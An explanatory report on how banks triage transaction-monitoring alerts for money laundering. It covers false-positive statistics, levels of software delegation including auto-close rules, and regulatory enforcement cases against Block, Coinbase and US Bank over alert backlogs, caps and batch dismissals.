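# Automated triage of bank transaction-monitoring alerts: false positives, backlogs and the conditions for letting software dismiss alerts

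## How an alert is raised, investigated and closed

Banks in most countries must by law monitor their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering (passing off criminal proceeds as legitimate money) and report any that look suspicious. This duty follows recommendations from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. In the process described in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023), a monitoring system raises an alarm, and a bank officer reviews it and either dismisses it or reports it to the authorities.

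An alert is a flag on a customer, an account or a single transaction that the bank has to resolve. The process can end in a report, called a suspicious activity report (SAR) in the United States and a suspicious transaction report in some other countries. SAR here covers both. Most alerts never lead to one. Analysts spend much of their time establishing that a customer did nothing wrong, so banks would like software to do more of the sorting and, in some cases, to close alerts that no person has looked at.

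### From the rule to the report

US banks must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. Some people split their cash into smaller sums to avoid that report, which is itself an offence called structuring. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, issued *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) jointly with four other federal regulators. It defines structuring by the person's intent to evade the report, regardless of the amounts, the days or the number of banks involved. Monitoring software has the amounts and dates of transactions but no record of the customer's intent.

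The rules work on amounts and dates. The US bank examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* (BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law), describes some typical filters. One picks out cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and another picks out smaller deposits, say $3,000 each, that add up to about $30,000 over 15 days. The manual also describes a badly set filter that flags customers only when their daily cash transactions exceed $10,000, and so misses people who stay just under that amount. These amounts may have to change, since the Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

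Suppose a customer deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and another $9,900 on Tuesday. The first filter generates an alert, which waits in a queue until a first-level analyst picks it up. The analyst opens the account history and the due-diligence file, which holds what the bank knows about the customer's identity, business and expected activity, and may then search news media and subscription databases. The analyst is looking for an ordinary explanation, such as that the customer is a restaurant that has deposited about this much after every weekend for six years. A student with a part-time job probably wouldn't have an ordinary explanation for the deposits. FinCEN states that transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR.

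If no explanation turns up, the alert goes to a second-level investigator, who builds a case by examining more months of transactions, linked accounts and the people on the other end of the transfers, then writes a conclusion and a recommendation. One person or a committee makes the final decision on whether to file a report. In a small bank the same employee may do several of these jobs.

*Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a federal regulation in the eCFR, sets the test. A bank must report transactions that total at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of three things: that the money comes from crime or the transaction serves to hide such money; that the transaction was designed to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements; or that it has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation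 after examining the facts. Our depositor's $19,800 is above the threshold. The bank doesn't have to prove a crime. It either files the SAR with FinCEN, without telling the customer, or closes the matter.

A bank may close an alert with little written record. The FFIEC manual still says that banks should document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report, with specific reasons, but it also refers examiners to newer guidance in which FinCEN says this is not required. If a bank chooses to document the decision, a short statement is usually enough. Keeping little or no record saves work, but it leaves less information for later reviewers to check and for training a model.

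A deeper difficulty with learning from these decisions is that the bank rarely learns whether they were correct. The manual calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment", and Jensen and Iosifidis note that banks generally hear little back about the reports they file. This report therefore distinguishes the correct decision from the recorded one. It uses "reportable alert" to mean an alert that a competent full investigation would have turned into a SAR, whether or not the bank filed one.

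### When the 30 days begin

A US bank must file a SAR within 30 calendar days of "initial detection" of facts that may justify one. If it has no suspect by then, it may take another 30 days to identify one, but it must always file within 60 days of initial detection. The bank must also telephone law enforcement at once about an ongoing laundering scheme or anything else that needs immediate attention.

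The October 2008 issue of FinCEN's *SAR Activity Review* explains that the filing period begins at "initial detection", when someone has conducted an appropriate review and concluded that the activity is suspicious. A software alert isn't enough, because an inheritance or a house sale can trigger a monitoring system just as well as a crime can. In one of its examples, a customer makes two $9,900 deposits, a teller notifies an analyst on the third day, and the analyst concludes that this is probably structuring. The period begins that day, even though the case still has to go to an investigator. In another, large wires suddenly begin to move between an import-export business and high-risk countries. The officer who sees the alert can't tell whether anything is wrong and passes it to an investigator, who needs ten days of research to reach a view. The period begins at the end of those ten days.

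An alert that nobody has opened therefore has no filing deadline. If the software raises an alert on 1 March and an analyst first reads it, and finds it suspicious, on 10 April, the SAR is due on 10 May, 70 days after the alert. The only limit on the wait is that banks should complete reviews in a "reasonable period of time", which depends on the facts and on the bank's own procedures. If software closes the alert on 2 March, then on this reading the filing period never starts, because nobody has concluded that the activity is suspicious.

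### What the percentages measure

Discussions of alert triage often use percentages that sound alike but mean different things. This report uses an invented bank, called the example bank, to distinguish them. Its monitoring software raises 10,000 alerts a month, of which 500 are reportable. Its analysts can work 9,000 a month, so without help they fall 1,000 further behind every month. The bank lets software dismiss 6,000 of the 10,000 alerts (close them without further investigation or report), and 30 of them are reportable.

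| | Reportable | Not reportable | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a person | 470 | 3,530 | 4,000 |
| Dismissed by software | 30 | 5,970 | 6,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The most commonly quoted figure is the false-positive share, the share of alerts that the bank closes without filing a SAR. If people investigated all 10,000 alerts correctly, they would close 9,500 this way, or 95%. With the software, the bank files at most 470 SARs, so the share rises to at least 95.3%. A missed crime therefore counts as a false positive in the bank's statistics, and nobody can tell from the figure alone whether a rule is noisy or a reviewer is careless.

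The industry calls this share, 95% at the example bank, the "false-positive rate". In statistics, that term means the share of all harmless cases that the system flags. If the bank monitors 2 million customers and each alert concerns a different one, the statistical rate is 9,500 out of roughly 2 million, or about 0.5%.

Eddin, Bono and colleagues use both senses of "false-positive rate" in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021). They cite rates of 95–98% for rule-based systems, using the industry's meaning. They then tune their triage model, a statistical model that scores alerts after the rules have raised them, to a rate of 20%, meaning that a fifth of harmless alerts still reach an analyst. The equivalent figure at the example bank is 37% (3,530 of 9,500).

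A bank can raise alerts by client, account or transaction, as Jensen and Iosifidis point out. Six unusual deposits by one customer may be one alert at one bank and six at another, so two banks with identical customers and equally good analysts can report different shares.

Two other measures matter more in deciding what software may safely dismiss. The capture rate, which statisticians call recall, is the share of reportable alerts that still reach a person after triage. Here it is 470 of 500, or 94%. The miss rate of the dismissed pile is the share of dismissed alerts that were reportable, here 30 of 6,000, or 0.5%. Both measures describe the same 30 mistakes. A bank can sound more careful by reporting that 99.5% of its dismissals were correct (the negative predictive value), but that figure is high largely because only one alert in twenty is reportable. Dismissing 6,000 alerts at random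 would be correct 95% of the time, yet it would dismiss about 300 reportable alerts and lower the capture rate to 40%.

The miss rate can also fall without the software catching any more reportable alerts. If the bank loosens its rules so that they raise another 6,000 obviously harmless alerts, and the software dismisses all of them, the miss rate halves to 0.25%. The same 30 reportable alerts are still among those dismissed, and the capture rate is still 94%.

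The capture rate counts only activity that raised an alert, and it is also much harder to measure. According to *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, an August 2026 white paper from the Dutch Banking Association, precision (the share of alerts worth investigating) is usually the only measure a bank can obtain directly in live use, because analysts investigate those alerts anyway. The bank has to estimate recall. The table can include the figure of 30 only because the bank is invented. To get that figure, a real bank would have to investigate alerts it had already dismissed.

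### How much to hand over

"Automation" can mean anything from sorting a list of alerts for analysts to deciding that they will get no list. The arrangements below are ordered from least to most delegation.

Ranking the queue leaves every decision with people. The software scores the alerts, and analysts start with the highest scores. This is harmless as long as the analysts get through the whole queue. At the example bank, without dismissals, 1,000 alerts go unread each month. If new high-scoring alerts keep arriving, analysts may never read the lowest-ranked ones, which has much the same effect as dismissing them, even though no one decided to do so.

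Software then prepares the file by collecting the account history, the due-diligence record and the news searches, and drafting a summary. This software is increasingly a language-model agent, a system built on a large language model that can look things up and write. The analyst still makes the decision, but works from material the software selected and can easily overlook a payment missing from the summary.

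When the software also recommends a decision, the analyst checks that recommendation instead of working out an answer. How much protection this check gives depends on whether analysts reopen the records or mostly click "agree".

Hibernation removes the alert from the analyst's queue without closing it, and new activity by the customer brings it back. This could work quite well for the two $9,900 deposits, since a third deposit would bring back the alert with the earlier two attached. But if the customer has already finished and doesn't come back, nothing reactivates the alert.

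In a software dismissal, an alert closes without a person looking at it first. In the usual design, as the Dutch Banking Association describes it, a model estimates the probability that an alert is a true hit, and alerts that score below a threshold chosen by the bank close automatically. Staff then check a random sample of the closed alerts, and people still decide whether to file a SAR. Eddin and colleagues call this "alert suppression", although the term fits the last arrangement better.

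Suppression, in the strict sense, prevents an alert from being raised. For example, if a bank raises the minimum for its cash filter from $7,000 to $9,000, the filter no longer flags a customer who deposits $8,500 a day. A bank can also suppress alerts by replacing its rules with a model that scores all customers and raises alerts only on those with high scores. Someone can sample or reopen a dismissed alert because it leaves a record, whereas suppressed activity leaves only the raw transactions. To find what a threshold excludes, the bank has to investigate a sample of cases from just below it.

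### How an auto-close rule is written

Software can dismiss alerts without machine learning. Oracle's *Auto-Close*, a chapter from the technical manual of a widely sold kind of monitoring product, describes how an administrator can set up automatic closure by filling in rows of a database table. Each row contains an attribute of the alert, an operator such as "=" or ">", a comparison value and the next step. The attributes include the alert's age, its score, the monitoring scenario that produced it and the number of earlier matches. If the comparison holds, the system moves on to the next set of tests listed in the row, or closes the alert if none is listed.

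A rule to close old, low-scoring structuring alerts might look like this (the values are invented):

| Set | Attribute | Operator | Value | Next set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scenario | = | cash structuring | 2 |
| 2 | Score | < | 20 | 3 |
| 3 | Age | > | 30 | none: close the alert |

The system closes an alert only if it passes all three tests. It checks the candidates regularly and skips any that an analyst has open. The administrator can write a comment in the rule, which the system then attaches to each alert it closes. Closed alerts stay available for audit, and staff can reopen them.

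These rows take account of what the customer did only through the score. If a good triage model produces the score, they are a three-line version of the Dutch design, but a crude score makes for crude dismissals. A rule may even close an alert without a finding that it was false. Oracle's *Using the Auto Closure Rules Widget*, the manual for another product, which seems to handle watch-list matches, has a pre-set rule that closes any event about a customer under 16. The bank has accepted in advance the risk that some of these matches are true.

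The same table could hold a one-row rule that closes any alert older than 30 days. At the example bank, before any triage, that rule would close the 1,000 alerts a month that analysts never reach. If those alerts resemble the rest, about 50 of them are reportable.

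## What counts and surveys say about false positives

The example bank's 95% false-positive share is invented, but software vendors, consultants and researchers quote a similar figure for real banks. Some of them have counted alerts, while others have copied the figure from someone who gave no source for it.

### Where the 95% comes from

Eddin and colleagues took their range of 95–98% from Lannoo and Parlour's *Anti-Money Laundering in the EU* (2021), a task-force report for the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Lannoo and Parlour write that the rate is "often around 95-98%", but cite no study, survey or bank as a source. Microsoft Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business, gives the same range in a blog post that calls banks' monitoring technology "antiquated".

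Eddin and colleagues measured false positives in about a year of data from an undisclosed bank, covering roughly half a million alerted transfers between 400,000 accounts. They counted an account as suspicious on a given day if it took part in a transfer that ended up in a suspicious activity report (SAR). Under 3% of the alerted accounts met that test, so more than 97% were false positives. The test is generous because it counts the accounts at both ends of a suspicious transfer, and one of them may belong to a victim.

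*The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) gives a wider range, 70–95%, taken from publications by four consultancies (EY, PwC, Bain and McKinsey), the oldest from 2010. The paper received funding from the SWIFT Institute, the research body of the bank-messaging network SWIFT. Redhead also conducted 63 interviews with compliance staff, regulators, police and others. The interviewees most often gave a false-positive rate of 80–90%, with 2–10% of alerts leading to a report.

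Those two ranges don't add up to 100%, probably because Redhead counts an alert as a false positive only if investigators find it neither unusual nor suspicious. That excludes, for example, an alert where an analyst finds the payment odd and passes it to the team that keeps the customer's file up to date, but files no SAR. If every alert closed without a SAR counts as false, as it does at some banks, his interviewees' estimates come to 90–98%.

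The largest count is in *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large US member banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, or about one for every 25 alerts. If each SAR came from exactly one alert, 96% of the alerts were false positives.

Danmarks Nationalbank's *Data-driven effort strengthens the fight against money laundering* (2021) uses real alarms from one large Danish bank. About 5% of the bank's automated alarms in 2019 ended up in a report "sent for further investigation" in the same year. Danish banks send their reports to a national financial intelligence unit, which checks them and forwards some to the police or other authorities. The wording suggests that the 5% covers only the forwarded reports, in which case the bank must have reported more than 5% of its alarms. The figure also excludes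 2019 alarms that led to a report in 2020. Danmarks Nationalbank, the country's central bank, describes the bank as representative of the sector, based on the number of reports per client and the proportion that go on to investigation. Neither comparison shows whether other Danish banks raise as many alarms per report.

Newer official figures mostly count reports, so they leave out alerts that banks close without filing one. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts the number of SARs at 4.8 million, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. These totals also include reports from casinos, money transmitters and other filers. The ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) attributes 2.6 million of fiscal 2024's 4.7 million SARs to depository institutions. At 25 alerts per report, those institutions would have had 65 million alerts that year, but this ratio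 comes from 19 large banks in 2017 and is an unreliable guide to all US banks in 2024.

*AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, a page by the vendor Sanction Scanner, gives a second-hand 2025 figure for alerts themselves, crediting the research firm Everest Group with finding that 2–4% end in a SAR. This fits the older counts, but the page is marketing for a product meant to reduce false positives. The better evidence is still several years old and puts the false-positive share at large banks at about 95% or a little higher.

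### Why 4% is not the conversion rate

Dividing 640,000 by 16 million gives 4%, but the share of alerts that led to a report may have been quite different. An analyst who finds six alerts on one customer may put all six into a single SAR. Other SARs begin without an alert, when a teller or account manager notices something and refers it to investigators.

Let *e* be the share of SARs that began without an alert, and *k* the average number of alerts behind each of the others. The share of alerts that ended in a SAR is then 4% × (1 − *e*) × *k*. The two totals fix neither quantity, and fairly ordinary values (invented here) move the answer a good deal:

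| SARs that began without an alert (*e*) | Alerts per remaining SAR (*k*) | Alerts that ended in a SAR | False-positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 4.0% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| 20% | 2 | 6.4% | 93.6% |
| 10% | 3 | 10.8% | 89.2% |

Some alerts from late 2017 also became SARs in 2018, but SARs from late-2016 alerts would roughly offset them.

The kind of business matters even more. Redhead cites an EY survey in which 14% of alerts in retail banking led to a report, against 5% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% (one in 500) in capital markets. A bank with an overall false-positive share of 95% could still have a team that almost never found anything to report, so the overall figure is not much help in choosing which alerts software may dismiss.

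The Bank Policy Institute survey also reports that, among the banks that kept records of inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of SARs led to one. This is a percentage of reports already filed, while the earlier 4% is the percentage of alerts that led to a report. The two can't be multiplied to show that 0.16% of alerts interest the police, because one is a median across some of the banks and the other is a pooled figure for all 19. Investigators can also use a report without sending the bank an inquiry.

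### What "false" leaves out

Bankers sometimes apply the term "false positive" to the reports as well. At a conference covered by AML Intelligence, a trade news outlet, Mijs of the European Banking Federation said that 90% of SARs "are so-called false positives". He may have had in mind a Europol finding, cited by Lannoo and Parlour, that public authorities further investigated only 10% of the EU's 1.1 million reports from 2019. Finance Finland, the Finnish industry's association, complains that banks there filed over 10,000 reports in 2019 and very few led to a pre-trial investigation or charges.

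A report that nobody followed up isn't necessarily false, though, because the authorities may have had no staff for it or other priorities. Redhead describes an earlier Europol survey, from 2017, more carefully, saying that about 10% of reports were likely to have immediate investigative value and that the intelligence units kept most of the rest for later use.

Banks usually don't find out whether an analyst was right to close a money-laundering alert. A monitoring specialist told Redhead that staff can confirm or rule out a sanctions match, and a fraud victim rings the bank, but "launderers don't leave a calling card". The analysts who close most alerts are often new graduates. One former investigator compared the first-level job to "drinking from a fire hose" and said managers cared mainly about volume. Some of the alerts these analysts close are surely reportable, so counting them as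 false positives inflates the false-positive share.

Filing reports on harmless activity lowers the false-positive share. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, argues in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* that the industry has gradually lowered its threshold for filing. When an alert matches a warning sign and the analyst can't fully verify that the transactions were legitimate, the bank files a report to protect itself from its regulator. Suppose the example bank's analysts got through all 10,000 alerts and filed on 300 harmless ones for this reason. The bank would file 800 SARs instead of 500, and its false-positive share would fall from 95% to 92%, even though its analysts had found no more crime.

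Nobody knows how common defensive filing is. The rise in SARs since 2022 is consistent with both defensive filing and an increase in fraud. The Wolfsberg Group argues that no reliable evidence shows a matching increase in useful information. That is true, but banks get so little feedback on their reports that they would be unlikely to have seen such evidence even if it existed.

### What investigators do with the reports

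Investigators can read a SAR without contacting the bank that filed it, so the 96% of SARs that draw no inquiry at the median bank may still be used. FinCEN gives 464 agencies access to its search tool, and they ran 2.5 million searches in fiscal 2025. A few federal agencies whose own systems connect to the data ran another 61.4 million. These totals probably include a lot of automated matching, and they cover every kind of report in the database, including that year's 21.5 million currency transaction reports.

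Figures on cases are more informative. FinCEN reports that in 88.6% of the cases opened in fiscal 2025 by criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, the main subject already had at least one filing. Only 11.7% of their investigations started from a filing. Much of the dispute over the value of SARs is about which of these percentages matters.

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) is good evidence that investigators use Bank Secrecy Act reports. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, surveyed 5,257 agents, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, and estimated that over 72% of such staff had used the reports between 2015 and 2018. They most often found the reports useful for identifying new subjects or expanding ongoing investigations. Agencies searched the report database for about 133,000 cases in 2018, 31% more than in 2014, though a case in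 which someone looked up a report didn't necessarily depend on it. In FinCEN's own user survey, 86% of respondents had used the data to open an investigation or examination, but this is weaker evidence because FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness.

Anthony (2026) relies on the second percentage in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He estimates from earlier years that the IRS opened 2,631 investigations, of which about 275 began with a report. But the 275 includes only investigations that began with SARs. Filings of all kinds started 11.7% of the investigations, or 308, and FinCEN attributes 89.3% of those to SARs. The 275 should therefore be compared with the 4.8 million SARs, not with all 28.7 million filings, most of which concern cash. That is still only one IRS investigation for every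 17,000 or so SARs.

That count covers only one agency, however. FinCEN reports the share of active FBI investigations with some link to a filing, which ranges from 15% for international terrorism to 48% for a programme against organised drug crime, but not how many investigations began with one. A link may mean little. Anthony recalls a former FinCEN director who was delighted that the FBI used his data, until he learned that agents valued it as a source of suspects' verified names and addresses.

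Anthony concludes that if reports mostly help once the police already suspect someone, the police should get a warrant for the bank records instead. His objection is mainly constitutional, but warrants also have a practical limit, because investigators have to know which bank to take them to. A shared database can connect reports from banks that don't know about each other's filings. In the 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's annual awards, investigators reviewed 16,172 filings, or more than 400 per case. These prosecutions are probably far from typical, but they show how a report that didn't start an investigation could still become useful later.

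The harm from wrongly dismissing an alert is therefore very uncertain. Most of the suspicious activity reports (SARs) that go unfiled as a result would never have started an investigation. Some might have supplied a name or an account number to a case two years later, but nobody can tell which ones when the alert is closed.

### Whether a high share is a fault

Even good rules can produce a false-positive share of 95% when the activity they detect is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of the example bank's 2 million customers do something reportable in a given month, and the rules flag 500 of them. The bank's 9,500 false alerts still come from only about 0.5% of its harmless customers. If the bank halved that error rate, it would still have 4,750 false alerts and a false-positive share of about 90%. To bring the share down to 50%, it would need rules that flagged only one harmless customer in 4,000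 and still caught the same 500 reportable cases.

Rules that precise would be hard to write, because a bank sees only its own customers' side of each payment and has no confirmed examples of laundering to base them on. Redhead describes a choice between casting a wide net, which catches a lot of innocent activity, and "spear-fishing" with detailed criteria, which raises few alerts but probably misses a lot.

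Whether a bank should flag transactions broadly depends on the costs of reviews and missed alerts. A review is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the alert is reportable, *L* is the monetary value of the harm from missing a reportable alert, and *c* is the cost of the review. At *p* = 5%, the harm from a miss has to be more than 20 times the cost of a review.

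The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute survey reported spending about $2.4 billion on this area of compliance. That would be $150 per alert if all of it had gone on alerts, but the true figure is presumably well below that because the money also paid for identity checks and other duties. Even at $150, reviewing an alert is worth the cost if a miss does more than $3,000 of harm. For EY's capital-markets alerts, where *p* is 0.2%, the harm would have to exceed $75,000.

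An alert can take much more work once it becomes a case. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, reports that FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours of work per suspicious activity report (SAR), while a Bank Policy Institute survey put the figure at 21.41 hours. Part of the gap seems to come from disagreement over what to include, since the banks want FinCEN to count the alert reviews, investigation and approvals that come before the form. Even if each alert takes only 20 minutes to review, an analyst needs more than eight hours to get through 25.

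The bank pays for the reviews, while most of the harm from a missed case falls on other people, so it is not surprising that industry and law enforcement judge the same volume of reports differently. When GAO asked about doubling the dollar thresholds for reporting, which would have cut the number of SARs in 2018 by 21%, law-enforcement agencies worried about losing intelligence, while some industry associations supported the change.

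The Wolfsberg Group wants banks to move beyond automated rules on transactions. It argues that they keep some rules mainly to show supervisors that they cover every published warning sign, even when they know from their own data that these rules lead to almost nothing. It wants banks to be free to drop those rules and move the analysts to risks that have appeared among their customers, using information about behaviour as well as payments. The group considers the alert-to-SAR ratio a poor measure of success because it is based on the number of reports, however useful they are. It also objects to the expectation, which it calls "No SAR/STR left behind", that a new system must catch everything that led to a report under the old one.

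Redhead's interviews lend this some support. His interviewees estimated that 50–60% of bank employees' own referrals end in a report, and several police officers and regulators found these reports more valuable than those from automated alerts. But employees refer only what strikes them as odd, and no employee watches most online transfers, so the success rate of referrals does not measure how much employees miss.

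The cost rule also partly supports the group. If only one in 10,000 of a monitoring rule's alerts is reportable, reviewing them at $150 each is hard to justify unless each miss does $1.5 million of harm. But the true rate is hard to know, because the bank's data show how often analysts filed a SAR on the rule's alerts, and analysts who have closed thousands of them in a row may no longer recognise a reportable one. Launderers might also learn which patterns a bank has stopped watching.

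The Wolfsberg Group proposes more feedback from the authorities. It also suggests that banks examine suspicious activity reports that began with an employee's referral, to see what the automated monitoring missed. This is a sensible way to find gaps in the rules, but it is less likely to uncover alerts that analysts wrongly closed, because those come to light only if someone later refers the same customer.

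The cost rule also assumes that a bank can always pay for another review. The example bank can't, because its software raises more alerts than its analysts can review. Each harmless alert they open takes up their time and also leaves another alert unread, which may be reportable.

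## What enforcement cases show about backlogs and mass dismissals

The example bank's software raises 10,000 alerts a month, and its analysts can work 9,000. After a year, 12,000 alerts are waiting. If the analysts take the oldest first, a new alert waits about 40 days while they work through those 12,000. After another year, the wait is about 80 days. In general, if *a* alerts arrive each month and analysts can work *s* of them, the backlog after *t* months is (*a* − *s*) × *t*, and a new alert's wait in months is that backlog divided by *s*.

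If the waiting alerts resemble the rest, about 600 of the 12,000 are reportable. Unread alerts have no filing deadline, so the bank can build up a backlog this large without filing any SAR late.

The bank can hire analysts, raise its thresholds so that fewer alerts arrive, or close alerts faster. With 11% more analysts, it could work 10,000 alerts a month, which would only stop the backlog from growing. With 22% more, it would need a year to clear the backlog of 12,000. To clear it in three months, the bank would have to work 14,000 alerts a month, and without new hires, analysts would have to spend 36% less time on each alert.

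Banks and payment firms have tried all of these, and the most detailed public record of the results is in regulators' enforcement orders. Regulators publish these orders against firms that failed, so the cases show how a backlog or a mass dismissal goes wrong, but not how often. They leave out any bank that raised a threshold, checked what it was missing and found nothing. The cases probably also lean towards failures that an examiner can count, such as a queue of 100,000 alerts, because carelessly closed alerts look like finished work until somebody reopens them.

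### When alerts outgrow the staff

Block runs Cash App, a payments app with tens of millions of users. New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), the state's main financial regulator, fined it $40 million for a backlog of alerts and several other failures, including weak identity checks. According to NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025), Block had about 18,000 alerts waiting in 2018 and over 169,000 by 2020. The company hadn't predicted how many more alerts its growing customer base would produce, or how many staff it would need. It had also introduced new monitoring tools that raised more alerts, and a firm that improves its detection in this way needs more reviewers to keep its backlog from growing.

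Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days after an alert to recommend for or against a SAR. Between February 2021 and September 2022, the average case investigation began 70 days after the alert, and the average SAR came 129 days after it. Some reports took more than a year. These averages may understate the delays, because the 129-day figure includes only alerts that had led to a report, and some of the slowest may still have been waiting.

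NYDFS objected that potentially criminal activity could continue while these alerts waited. It didn't accuse Block of wrongly dismissing them. How much a delay matters depends on how the report is used. A detective who looks up a name two years later can use a SAR filed in the fifth month nearly as well as one filed in the first. But if the account is still passing on stolen money, a four-month delay leaves enough time to empty it.

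Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts by late 2021. It settled with NYDFS in 2023 for $100 million, half as a penalty and half to be spent on compliance. A summary by the law firm White & Case, *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million*, gives much the same causes as at Block: Coinbase couldn't predict or manage the growth in alerts and had too few compliance staff.

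The growth was fast. Payments Dive, a trade news site, reports NYDFS's finding that transaction activity in November 2021 was 25 times its level in January 2020, or growth of about 16% a month. Alerts may grow more slowly than transactions and still overwhelm a fixed staff. If the example bank's alerts grew by 10% a month, its backlog after a year would be about 106,000 alerts instead of 12,000, and its analysts would need almost a year to read them.

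### Clearing the queue in a hurry

Coinbase hired more than 1,000 outside contractors to "burn through" what remained of the backlog. *US Crypto Exchange Consents to $100M DFS Settlement for AML Compliance Failures*, a summary by another law firm, BakerHostetler, describes the results. An audit firm checked about 73,000 alerts that three contractors had cleared (presumably companies, since they averaged some 24,000 alerts each), and more than half failed. The failure rate was 96% in one contractor's sample and 73% in a sample of one kind of alert cleared by another.

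Coinbase learned this from the audit firm in July 2022. It had agreed in February to report such problems to NYDFS as they arose, but it did not do so until July, according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *NYDFS Announces $100 Million Settlement with Coinbase* (2023).

These alarming failure rates measure how the contractors worked, and a bad review can still reach the right decision. A reviewer might correctly close an alert but skip a search or leave out the reasons for closing it. If a contractor closed the example bank's whole backlog without reading it, the work would fail every quality check. About 95% of the closures would still be correct, but the contractor would miss every reportable alert.

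Comparing the 96% with a triage model's miss rate of 0.5% therefore doesn't show that software is safer. For a fair comparison, someone would have to fully reinvestigate the same closed alerts for both the people and the model, and count those that should have become SARs. The three contractors are also unrepresentative of ordinary bank analysts. They were working through an old backlog with little supervision, and Coinbase may have chosen them for the audit because it already doubted their work.

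Still, people closed tens of thousands of alerts at Coinbase without an adequate review. A rule that a person must close every alert gives little protection if the person has no time to read it. Hurrying also saves less time than it seems to. If contractors cleared the example bank's 12,000 waiting alerts and half of the reviews failed an audit, 6,000 alerts would go back into the queue, and the bank would also have paid for the audit.

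A hurried reviewer is also likely to consider each alert separately, which can hide schemes spread across many accounts. One SAR that NYDFS describes in the Block case concerned 91 people who held 16,811 accounts and had made 19,518 transactions worth $1.6 million in total, or about $95 per account. NYDFS used the example to criticise Block's limits on opening accounts, not its alert reviews, but it shows how little an analyst might find in any single account.

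Some firms have closed alerts with hardly any review. At the New York branch of Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, staff cleared alerts in ways the bank's written procedures didn't allow, according to Ballard Spahr's *2016 Year in Review* (2017), a law firm's account of the NYDFS order. The branch also failed to track thousands of alerts. The consultant who discovered these problems was there only because NYDFS had installed one after earlier trouble with the bank's controls.

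A year later, NYDFS brought charges against another bank over 855 "batch-waived" alerts. According to the law firm Orrick (2017), NYDFS alleged that staff at the bank's New York branch cleared the alerts without reviewing them, explaining why they hadn't, or having written approval for the batch.

An auto-close rule like Oracle's also dismisses alerts in batches, but a reviewer can later sample those closures, which is impossible with alerts that a branch never tracked. Software dismissal can therefore be easier to audit than dismissal by people, if somebody has written down why the rule is safe.

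### Fitting the alerts to the staff

The Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) describes how US Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the country, kept its workload down by limiting the number of alerts. Each month a tool called Security Blanket scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer, added up the scores for each account or customer, and raised alerts on the highest totals. The software's vendor had recommended producing a fixed number of alerts instead of one for every score above a set level of risk. An account with a high score therefore raised no alert if enough other accounts scored higher.

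The bank also ran 22 rules, which it called Queries, and capped the six that raised the most alerts. It used some form of fixed limit from at least 2009 until 2014.

In the queue formula, a cap lowers *a*, the number of alerts that arrive, but does not change *s*. If the example bank capped its alerts at 9,000 a month, its backlog would immediately stop growing and the department would look well run, but the 1,000 lowest-scoring cases each month would not appear in any queue or statistic.

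Staff at US Bank knew that the limits were tied to staffing levels, and bank documents recorded the link as early as 2005, according to the Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) adds that in 2012 the bank had over $340 billion in assets but only 30 investigators (the Department of Justice counted 32). In 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer had forecast a 47% rise in alerts and warned the chief compliance officer that his staff were "stretched dangerously thin". The chief compliance officer didn't provide more staff and instead limited monitoring to what the existing staff could handle.

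Other banks have done something similar. In February 2010, FinCEN and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced an action against Wachovia for capping its alerts. Paul, Weiss' *New York DFS Issues $11 Million Fine for AML Deficiencies* reports that NYDFS later accused the New York branch of NongHyup, a South Korean bank, of manipulating thresholds only to reduce its workload.

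The regulators objected that these banks had based their limits on how many analysts they had. Raising a threshold isn't wrong in itself, since any threshold leaves something out. NYDFS made a related objection in the Block case. When using data from one of its suppliers, Block's system raised no alert on a Bitcoin transfer until more than 1% of the receiving wallet's exposure was to wallets connected with terrorism. Sending any money to such wallets is illegal, and Block had no risk analysis to justify a threshold above zero.

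### The test that US Bank stopped

In below-threshold testing, investigators review a sample of cases that fell just short of raising an alert. If almost none leads to a SAR, the bank is probably missing little suspicious activity just below the threshold. If many do, the bank should lower the threshold and sample again below the new one.

US Bank did this from 2007 until April 2012. In November 2011 its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions in these tests over the previous year had led to a SAR.

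The 19 large banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey filed about one SAR for every 25 alerts, so the cases that US Bank had decided not to examine were perhaps a dozen times as likely to lead to a SAR as an ordinary alert at those banks. Under the previous section's cost rule, when half of the cases are reportable, a $150 review is worthwhile if a miss does more than $300 of harm.

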